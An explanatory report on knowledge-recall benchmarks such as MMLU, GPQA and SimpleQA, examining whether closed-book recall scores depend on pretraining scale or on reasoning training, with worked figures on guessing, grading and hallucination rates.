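# Knowledge-recall benchmarks: how far scores depend on pretraining scale and how far on reasoning training

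## What knowledge-recall tests measure and how models acquire what they test

A knowledge-recall benchmark is a set of questions that tests whether a language model can produce facts, such as the name of a prizewinner or the date of a treaty, without looking them up. Other benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and programming, set problems whose answers a solver can work out from the question itself. AI developers often claim that recall scores depend on the model's size and the amount of text used in its first stage of training, while problem-solving scores depend more on a later stage that trains the model to write out long working before it answers.

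### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It does this using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and has no separate database of facts. If a model without a search tool correctly names the capital of Mongolia, the answer came from its weights. Researchers call the facts stored there parametric knowledge.

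Training adjusts the parameters, and its cost is usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications). *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard estimate:

C ≈ 6NT

Here C is training compute, N the number of active parameters and T the number of tokens processed. The six comes from about two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to correct it. For example, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. That comes to 6 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10¹⁰, or 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

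In a dense model, every parameter is active, meaning that it takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits many of its layers into parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so only some of its parameters are active for any one token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, describes two mixture-of-experts models. The smaller, Flash, has 284 billion parameters in total, but each layer routes a token to 6 of its 256 specialised experts (plus one that every token shares), so only 13 billion parameters are active per token. The larger, Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active. DeepSeek-AI trained Flash on 32 trillion tokens and Pro on 33 trillion, which by the formula makes roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ and 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pro is therefore 5.6 times as large as Flash by total parameters, but a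 little under 4 times as large by active parameters or compute. Anyone who claims that recall follows scale has to specify whether they mean total parameters, active parameters or compute.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the text. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award went to Michio Sugeno." After "Michio", the model assigns probability to many surnames, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make "Sugeno" a little more probable in that position. A full run repeats this for trillions of tokens. One example of pretraining text, the 50-billion-token collection in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, is 60% high-quality web data, 20% mathematics, 7% Wikipedia, 5% scientific papers, and smaller shares of other material.

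Models learn consistent patterns much more easily than arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Spelling and matching parentheses are consistent, so errors in them disappear as models grow. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the difference with photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but no algorithm can reliably label them with the pet's birthday. The hardest facts to learn are long-tail facts, which appear in few training documents. A model can't infer them from other facts, so it has to store them more or less as they stand. This is the intuitive reason to expect recall to depend on the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

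Post-training is all training after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good responses to example requests. For instance, an example might pair a long email and the request "summarise this in one sentence" with a good summary.

Reasoning training, by contrast, is a form of reinforcement learning in which a program rewards the model for correct final answers. For example, given the problem "How many three-digit whole numbers have digits that add up to 4?", the model generates perhaps eight attempts. The program compares each final answer with 10, and the training algorithm makes the text of the successful attempts more probable. Nobody has to supply the working. Over many such problems, mostly in mathematics and code, models come to write long working, called thinking, before they answer. Some models let the user switch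 thinking on or off; DeepSeek-V4 has three settings, from no thinking to a maximum. The reward in this example provides information about the answer to the problem but not about facts such as who won a prize in 2010, so one might expect reasoning training to do little for recall.

The stages are less distinct than this outline suggests. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists a "mid-training" stage and a stage for longer documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. DeepSeek-AI trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then trained a single model to imitate them all. A comparison of a model before and after reasoning training may therefore include the effects of several other changes. Mathematics also makes up a fifth of the small pretraining mix above, so pretraining contributes somewhat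 to problem-solving.

### What the tests ask

Three test formats are common. Multiple-choice exams offer a fixed set of answers, and blind guessing scores 25% with four options and 10% with ten. The best-known is MMLU, which covers school, university and professional subjects. Short factual questions, such as those in OpenAI's SimpleQA, have one brief, checkable answer and no options. Researchers call accuracy on these short-form factuality. The third format is a problem whose answer can be derived, as in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school pupils. Its answers are whole numbers from 000 to 999, so guessing rarely works.

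The formats don't line up neatly with recall and derivation, as three sample questions show:

- Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? (Michio Sugeno.)
- What volume do 8 grams of helium fill at 0 °C and one atmosphere: 11.2, 22.4, 44.8 or 179.2 litres? (44.8.)
- How many three-digit whole numbers have digits that add up to 4? (10.)

The award question comes from SimpleQA, and no amount of thinking will yield "Sugeno" if the name is not in the weights. The digit question needs only patience, though a remembered counting formula shortens the work. The helium question needs both. A solver must recall that a mole of helium weighs 4 grams and that a mole of gas fills 22.4 litres under these conditions, and must then divide and multiply. (Someone who forgets to divide gets 179.2.)

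Even SimpleQA leaves a little room for inference. The answer to one of its questions is the exact date the album *Cry Pretty* was certified gold, October 23, 2018. A model that can recall that the album was released in September 2018 can at least rule out earlier dates.

Most exams resemble the helium question. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 questions written by subject experts, some multiple-choice and some short-answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes a list of tests with its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. The list includes a refined set of 1,000 of these questions, half classed as reasoning and half as knowledge. It also describes GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions on which experts with doctorates score 65% and skilled non-experts 34%. The non-experts could search the web, so looking up the facts was evidently not enough.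 A "knowledge benchmark" is one that tests recall more than reasoning, though the balance varies from test to test.

### Closed-book testing and grading

A test of parametric knowledge has to remove other sources of facts. In closed-book testing, the model answers without search, documents or other tools. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for its 6,000 questions on business, law, health and other professional fields.

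Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their example is a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure", because a contradiction counts even when it is hedged. "I don't know" is graded as not attempted, and declining to answer in this way is called abstention.

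A second language model grades each response by comparing it with the reference answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses by hand and disagreed with the grader on two. *Cortex* (2026) uses a shorter grading prompt with the same three labels, but it counts an incomplete answer as incorrect, whereas the original definition would count it as "not attempted" if it did not contradict the reference answer. Small differences between SimpleQA scores from different laboratories may therefore come from the grader.

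Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate measures confident wrong answers and has two common definitions. OpenAI divides the wrong answers on SimpleQA by all questions. Jackson and colleagues divide wrong answers by the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so their rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it lacks the right one. In their tests, GPT-5 at its high setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The 81% applies to the remaining 61% of questions, so GPT-5 answered about half of all questions wrongly, which would be its hallucination rate under OpenAI's definition.

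OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the shares of correct, incorrect and unattempted SimpleQA answers for two of the company's small models. The other rows here are calculated from those shares.

| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Not attempted | 52% | 1% |
| Incorrect, of all questions (OpenAI's hallucination rate) | 26% | 75% |
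| Incorrect, of all questions not answered correctly (Jackson and colleagues' rate) | 33% | 99% |
| Correct, of questions attempted | 46% | 24% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it attempted nearly every question and was wrong three times out of four. Some of its correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, and gpt-5-thinking-mini might have scored higher if it had guessed more. Post-training can change how often a model guesses, so accuracy can move by some points without any change in the facts stored in its weights. Jackson and colleagues also told every model to answer only if confident, which is fair for measuring reliability but makes accuracy a less direct measure of knowledge.

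Models can also have similar hallucination rates but different accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o1 and GPT-4.5 had almost the same hallucination rate (20% and 19%), while their accuracy was 55% and 78%. On the current AA-Omniscience leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

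### The claim, taken apart

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) contains a well-known version of the claim. It describes pretraining (which it calls unsupervised learning) and reasoning as "two axes of intelligence", and presents GPT-4.5 as a step along the first and o1 and o3-mini as steps along the second. The scores seem to fit this description. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.5 scored 62.5% and o3-mini scored 15%, while on the 2024 AIME, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% and o3-mini, at its high setting, scored 87.3%.

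That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because o3-mini is a small model as well as a reasoning model. In *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), OpenAI attributed the low score of the similar o1-mini to its size, since smaller models typically have less world knowledge. GPT-4.5's 36.7% on the AIME was also far above the 9.3% of GPT-4o, an earlier model without reasoning training, so pretraining seems to have raised both kinds of score.

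DeepSeek-AI makes a similar claim about its two V4 models, saying that Flash trails Pro on knowledge because it has fewer parameters but comes close on reasoning when allowed more thinking. Before post-training, Pro scored 55.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA and Flash scored 30.1%. The gap was smaller on MATH, a set of competition problems, where Pro scored 64.5% and Flash 57.4%. In an interview with Big Technology, Mark Chen of OpenAI cautioned against treating knowledge and reasoning as competing: "You need knowledge to build reasoning on top of."

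The claim contains three propositions, and any of them could fail without the others.

1. *Knowledge scores track pretraining scale.* Evidence against this would be models with similar parameter and token counts but very different recall, or new small models that keep overtaking older large ones. DeepSeek-AI's results include a mild case. Flash, before post-training, slightly outscored the older DeepSeek-V3.2 on the corrected SimpleQA, 30.1% to 28.3%, with less than half the total parameters. DeepSeek-AI credits better architecture, data and training methods, though a difference in the number of training tokens could also play a part.

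2. *Reasoning training adds little to knowledge scores.* The damaging observation would be a model whose closed-book accuracy rose substantially after reasoning training, by more than extra guessing could explain. A complication is that a fact may be present in the weights and still fail to come out when someone asks for it, so thinking could raise a score without adding any facts.

3. *The two kinds of score will therefore advance at different rates.* The "therefore" needs more than the other two propositions. It also depends on how fast developers expand each stage of training and on how much room the tests have left at the top. If pretraining lifts problem-solving about as much as it lifts recall, or if both kinds of score rise in step from one generation of models to the next, the prediction fails.

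Published scores cover the most models, but they reflect all the possible causes at once, and regressions across released models can only partly separate those causes. Comparisons before and after reasoning training come closer to isolating the effects of the stages after pretraining, as do experiments that switch thinking on and off or reward recall directly. Storage theory and controlled pretraining runs come closer to isolating the effects of model size and data, but usually in models much smaller than the ones people use.

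## The score record of MMLU and its successors

The best scores on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) roughly doubled between 2020 and 2023 and then barely moved, while scores on mathematics tests kept rising. This suggests that recall and derivation advance at different rates, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because of how MMLU works.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Some need only recall, such as "How many chromosomes do all human somatic cells contain?" The answer is 46, but GPT-3 chose 23, the number of pairs. Others need only calculation, such as finding how many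 daps equal 42 baps if 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The answer is 40. In the original procedure, the model reads up to five solved examples and then the question, and the researchers take the most probable of the letters A to D as its answer, without having the model write any working.

### The record from 2020 to 2024

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on MMLU. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters all scored about 25%, no better than guessing, and the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%. That suggests that exam knowledge needs scale. However, UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other sets of questions, scored 48.9%. Its pretraining also differed from GPT-3's, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole difference. Still, even in 2020, a much smaller model could outscore a larger one with the right training.

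DeepMind's Gopher reached 60% in December 2021. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports 67.6% for Chinchilla, a much smaller model from the same company, so the number of parameters alone did not determine the score. An expert forecast had put the best score in June 2023 at 63.4%, which Chinchilla passed fifteen months early. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that over the next year GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and other leading models scored between 86% and 87%, and GPT-4o scored only about one point higher.

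| Model | Date | Score | Corrected for guessing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13 billion parameters) | September 2020 | 26.0% | 1% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | September 2020 | 43.9% | 25% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| UnifiedQA | September 2020 | 48.9% | 32% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 60.0% | 47% | *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* |
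| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 67.6% | 57% | *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4% | 82% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 87.4% | 83% | Wang and colleagues |

Crowd workers without specialist training scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real exam results where available and educated guesses otherwise.

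### Correcting for guesses

The corrected column comes from a simple model of guessing. Suppose a language model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. It will get a quarter of the rest right, so its score is s = k + 0.25(1 − k), which rearranges to:

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

For the largest GPT-3, k, the estimated share of known answers, is (0.439 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 25%. For GPT-4 it is (0.864 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 82%. The raw score nearly doubled, but k more than tripled.

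Models can often rule out some options before guessing. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, but knows nothing else, will score 50%, and the formula will give k as 33% even though the model doesn't know a single answer. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much this matters. They took small groups of questions on one topic, pooled all the options into a single list, and asked the model to match each question to its answer. This should hurt a model that relies on ruling out weak options, because it has many more to rule out, but not one that recognises the right answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 89.8% to 88.6%, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 42.6% to 25.0%. The longer prompt probably didn't cause these drops. In a control on reading-comprehension questions, where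 the other options in the pool came from unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well as with ordinary multiple choice. If the same holds for older models, the guessing correction still overstates what the weak ones knew, and the real rise since GPT-3 was steeper than the table suggests.

### Exam scores and training compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, cite work by Owen (2024) for the finding that benchmark scores tend to follow a rough S-curve, both as training compute grows and over time. They use the same shape in their own model of scores:

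score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The score depends on the language model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and α, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability. With α set to 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Its score rises to 88% with two more units of capability, but only to 98% with another two, so a flat stretch near the top doesn't by itself mean that models have stopped improving. On a four-option exam, the curve starts at about 25%, and faulty questions can keep it from reaching 100%.

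Scores at the bottom of the curve are equally uninformative. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, which gave no reason to expect 43.9% from the next one. Ho and colleagues, again citing Owen, say that forecasting is especially hard before a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, fitted scores to estimated compute on two benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and the hardest level of the MATH competition problems. On GPQA Diamond, most models below 10²⁴ FLOP scored close to chance. Above that, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH, it rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter. MATH has no answer options to guess from, so its gain should be compared with the GPQA gain corrected for guessing, which is 12 / 0.75, or 16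 points. In these data, more pretraining compute went with about equal gains on a test that needs a lot of specialist knowledge and on one that needs little, which is some evidence against the view that pretraining mainly improves recall.

Compute explains only part of the variation, though. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the June 2023 version scored 33% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek-V2, a year newer, scored 42% with about a twentieth of the compute. Epoch AI left out o1 and many other top models because it had no compute estimates for them.

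Recent scores no longer follow the fit. Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% on GPQA with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the fit's rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a score of 89% would have needed more than a thousand times as much. Yet Eltahir and colleagues recorded 88.7% on GPQA questions for Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller, cheaper models. Google is very unlikely to have used that much compute on it, so better data and training methods, including reasoning training, probably account for much of the rise.

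### Recall and calculation within the exam

An overall MMLU score combines very different subjects. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced Gopher, describes the exam as testing logical and mathematical reasoning as well as world knowledge. In 2020, nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects were technical ones that emphasised mathematics or calculation. GPT-3 could complete the acronym for the order of operations in arithmetic, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that it learned facts more readily than procedures.

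Later models showed the same pattern. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses archived answers from 4,272 models on an online leaderboard. On most questions in subjects such as high-school mathematics and abstract algebra, the average model was wrong more often than right.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) examines which tasks benefit from chain of thought (CoT), in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. It collects 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers, each between a model answering directly and one prompted to use CoT. CoT raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average was 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without.

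They also ran their own tests on 14 models without reasoning training, and divided the MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. This crude test separated the questions where writing out the working helped from the rest about as well as anything else they tried. Here are the results for GPT-4o, with the last two rows calculated from the others.

| Gain from step-by-step working, GPT-4o | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
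|---|---|---|
| Share of questions with an equals sign | 10% | 44% |
| Gain on the whole exam, in points | 4.2 | 17.7 |
| Part of that gain from equals-sign questions | 2.4 | 17.1 |
| Average gain on an equals-sign question | 23 | 39 |
| Average gain on any other question | 2 | 1 |

Writing out the reasoning improved scores greatly on the tenth of MMLU that involves calculation and very little on the rest. Sprague and colleagues attribute as much as 95% of the MMLU gain to questions where an equals sign appears in either the question or the model's response, but that figure is close to the top of the range. The median across their 14 models is 62%, and the figure for Llama 2 7B is only 10%. The test is also slightly circular, because a question counts as mathematical if the model writes an equation in its response.

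Another of their experiments helps to explain the pattern. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Llama 3.1 70B scored 39% when it answered directly. It scored 42% when it first wrote a plan as a short program and then answered immediately, and 95% when it also worked through the plan step by step. Most of the benefit came from carrying out the steps and keeping track of the results, which doesn't help with a question like the one about chromosomes.

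### What MMLU-Pro changed

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro because MMLU no longer separated the leading models. They ran eight small models on the original exam and removed every question that more than four models answered correctly. They then added university-level problems, many of which require calculation. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options and had experts check the result. The new exam has 12,032 questions, and 83% have ten options.

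GPT-4o scored 72.6%, against 87.4% on MMLU, and its lead over GPT-4 Turbo widened from about 1 point to 9. Almost all of that lead came from subjects that involve calculation:

| Subject | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.8% | 76.1% | +13.3 |
| Physics | 61.0% | 74.7% | +13.7 |
| Engineering | 35.9% | 55.0% | +19.1 |
| History | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 |
| Law | 51.2% | 51.0% | −0.2 |
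| Psychology | 78.3% | 79.2% | +0.9 |

This is some of the best evidence in the exam record that the two kinds of score can diverge. But it comes from one pair of models, whose sizes OpenAI hasn't published, and it isn't evidence about reasoning training, since GPT-4o had none.

MMLU-Pro is still partly a knowledge test. Wang and colleagues examined 120 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and attributed 39% to flawed reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to calculation errors.

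### Why MMLU scores flattened

Some of the marks that models missed were unattainable because the answer key was wrong or the question made no sense. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, and published the results as MMLU-Redux. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, and they found errors in 57% of the Virology questions they checked. The answer key for one logic question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although the two mean the same thing. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that the exam never includes. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on Virology as a whole but 93% on the questions that the experts judged sound.

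Faulty questions can't explain the whole plateau in MMLU scores. GPT-4o missed 12.6% of the questions. If it was marked wrong on every faulty one, those would account for about half of its errors, and a model that answered all the sound questions correctly would score around 94%.

Much of the exam also tests widely available facts. Wang and colleagues removed 5,886 questions, more than a third of MMLU, because a majority of eight small models answered them correctly. Independent guessing would produce such a majority on fewer than 3% of questions. Some of these models had only 6 or 7 billion parameters, so the facts behind the questions (or clues in the wording of the options) must be fairly common in training text. Larger models cannot improve on questions that small models already get right.

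Contamination, the presence of test questions and answers in the training data, may have helped scores reach the plateau sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs of it in 2020 and found none, and they noted that most of their sources keep questions and answers on separate pages. Gema and colleagues found that some later models matched the answer key in Professional Law and Formal Logic at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. A model that worked out the answers should disagree with a wrong key, so these models may have memorised it. It is unclear how many points this added overall.

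The flat stretch in MMLU scores in 2023 and 2024 seems to reflect slow progress in knowledge as well as an exam with few hard questions left. The scores for history, law and psychology above hardly changed between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, even though a score of 51% in law leaves plenty of room to improve. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023 and GPT-4o scored 1.77 fourteen months later, while the long-run trend among leading models was 0.55 a year. MMLU is one of the 38 benchmarks, so this isn't fully independent evidence.

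### Early, but not unusually fast

MMLU was saturated at an early date, but not quickly after its release in September 2020. The best scores took two and a half years to reach the plateau. Over that period the corrected score rose from 25% for the largest GPT-3 model (or 32% for UnifiedQA) to 82%, an average of at most 23 points a year.

GPQA came out in late 2023 and needs much more reasoning than MMLU. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond set at the time, or 19% after correction for guessing. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88.7%, or 85% corrected, and other models may well have reached that level sooner. The corrected score therefore rose 66 points in under three years, or about 23 points a year, which is similar to the rate on MMLU. The questions and test conditions weren't identical, so the match is only rough. Still, MMLU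 does not seem to have saturated any faster than GPQA. It saturated first mainly because it started three years earlier.

### Harder exams and current scores

GPQA tests derivation as well as recall, since looking up the facts is not enough to answer its questions. The full set has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The Diamond set contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the skilled non-experts got wrong. In the pooling test, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 7.5 points on GPQA, compared with about 1 on MMLU-Pro, so part of a high GPQA score still seems to come from ruling out implausible options.

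Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 72.6% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o worked step by step, which added about 19 points, so it would have scored around 54% without that working. Eltahir and colleagues told their models to answer directly and switched thinking off where they could. If this kept Gemini from working through the questions first, the best direct-answer score rose by about 36 points in a little over two years, on an exam where nearly half the questions involve calculation. However, Gemini 3.6 Flash, from the same product line, scored only 77.6% on MMLU-Pro and 64.8% on GPQA under the same rules. Gaps that large might mean that the newer model did some hidden working or had trained on similar questions.

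*Humanity's Last Exam* covers a wider range of subjects than GPQA. According to *SCOPE* (2025), they range from topology and quantum mechanics to history, literature and linguistics, and many of the questions include images or diagrams. A question about an obscure historical text may depend entirely on recall, while one in topology may need a long derivation from well-known definitions. A rise in the overall score could therefore come from better recall or better reasoning. The version used by Artificial Analysis labels half of its questions as knowledge and half as reasoning, but it would be more useful here if the two halves had separate scores.

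### What a plateau on exam facts can show

The plateau on MMLU is good evidence that by 2023 the leading models had learned most of what standard courses and textbooks cover. It provides very little evidence about their knowledge of long-tail facts, because the exam contains so few of them. If 2% of its questions concerned such facts, a model that went from knowing none of them to knowing all of them would gain only 1.5 points, since it would already have guessed a quarter of them correctly. The leading models in 2024 differed by about that much.

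In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that training data might become a bottleneck because people write far less about esoteric subjects than about everyday ones. They tried to get around this by giving a small model extra pretraining on 1.6 million legal case summaries, but its score on Professional Law rose only from 32.8% to 36.1%.

Models still have plenty of knowledge left to acquire. Leading models approach 90% on MMLU-Pro, but the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a set of closed-book questions from professional fields, is 68%. Questions like these, which cover less common facts and have no answer options, are a much better test of whether recall is still improving.

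## The score record of short factual questions

The best closed-book scores on short factual questions have risen quickly since 2024, faster than one might expect if recall improved only as fast as developers could expand pretraining. But the way researchers choose and grade the questions distorts part of the record.

### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

Researchers used to measure short-form factuality with two question sets, TriviaQA (2017) and Natural Questions (2019). By October 2024, leading models did so well that OpenAI considered both sets saturated and released SimpleQA as a harder replacement.

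People hired by OpenAI wrote SimpleQA's 4,326 questions while browsing the web. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time. For example, a writer could ask in which city Barack and Michelle Obama met, but not where they met, because both "Chicago" and the name of their law firm would be right.

The writer then read answers from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. Usually all four were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one with GPT-3.5, which let in slightly easier questions and made the test more useful for small models.

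Another person answered each question without seeing the writer's answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed. In a final check, Wei and colleagues had someone else answer 1,000 of the questions and found real faults in 2.8% of them, so a model that knew everything would score about 97%. One fault was that reputable sources gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

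The facts are obscure but publicly available. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions, and developers routinely use it for pretraining. When a leading model gets one of these questions wrong, the answer was probably in its training text, and the model failed either to store it or to produce it.

### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes several faults in the original test. It has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model could gain or lose almost 3 points on that topic alone. It also graded numbers too strictly. The answer key gives 2,111,578 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the grader marked 2,111,532 as wrong.

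Haas and colleagues at Google cut the set to 1,000 questions and recorded the F1 score (explained below) of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at each step.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source document | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI developers' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0% |
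| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove questions on which sources conflict | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range of values for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that three older models all answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The corrections made the test easier, but the last step made it harder again. The more lenient grading of numbers raised the score by 2 points on the same questions and model.

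The search for conflicting sources removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%), far more than the 3% that Wei and colleagues had estimated. Part of the reason may be that the earlier steps favoured questions that the three older models got wrong. Choosing such questions also tends to select those with wrong answer keys, because a model that knows the fact is still marked wrong.

The remaining questions mostly test recall. Haas and colleagues classify only 3.7% of the questions as needing reasoning and 7.3% as needing several steps. One question asks for the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, which a model can work out if it knows when each was born.

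### The F1 score

Both versions of SimpleQA combine two measures, accuracy and the share of attempted questions that a model answers correctly. The F1 score is their harmonic mean. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a is the share attempted, then:

F1 = 2 · c · (c/a) / (c + c/a) = 2c / (1 + a)

On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and answered 19.2% of the full set correctly, so it was right on 54.1% of its attempts. Its F1 was 2 × 0.192 / 1.355, or 28.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same F1, 28.2%, but it attempted 96.9% of the questions and answered 27.8% of the full set correctly, almost 9 points more than Claude Opus 4.

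Suppose Claude Opus 4 had guessed on every question it declined. If 10% of the guesses had been right, its accuracy would have risen to 25.7%, but its F1 would have fallen to the same figure. If 20% had been right, both would have risen to 32.1%. A guess raises the expected F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, which here means more than 14%.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that F1 rewards some unreliable guesses. They suggest an alternative that gives one point for a correct answer, gives none for declining, and deducts p points for a wrong answer. With p set to 9, a model would have to get more than 90% of its attempts right to score above zero, and none of the eight models they tested did.

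### The best published scores

The latest score in the table below comes from Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). A dash means that the source gives only accuracy.

| Published | Model | Test | Accuracy | F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 38.2% | 38.4% | Wei and colleagues |
| October 2024 | o1-preview | SimpleQA | 42.7% | 44.8% | Wei and colleagues |
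| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | SimpleQA | 62.5% | – | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SimpleQA Verified | 55.3% | 55.6% | Haas and colleagues |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | SimpleQA Verified | 72.1% | – | Google DeepMind |

The record appears to fall in 2025 because Haas and colleagues, who call Gemini 2.5 Pro's score the state of the art, did not include GPT-4.5 among the 13 models they tested. On the original questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 55.1%. It attempted nearly all of them, so its accuracy must have been about the same, which is 7 points below GPT-4.5's.

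Google DeepMind reports 54.5% accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, slightly below the 55.3% in the table. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so this difference means little. The rise from 54.5% to 72.1% is much too large to be noise, and it can't be the result of more guessing, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had already attempted 98.9% of the questions in the tests by Haas and colleagues. Google has since released several newer models, so a model could probably now score higher than 72.1%.

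### Questions that older models failed

Suppose two models each know half of a large set of facts, independently of each other. If a researcher keeps only the questions the first model gets wrong, the first will score 0% and the second will still score 50%, even though both know the same number of facts. Real benchmarks select questions much less strictly, but this also lowers the scores of the models used as filters and, to some extent, those of similar models.

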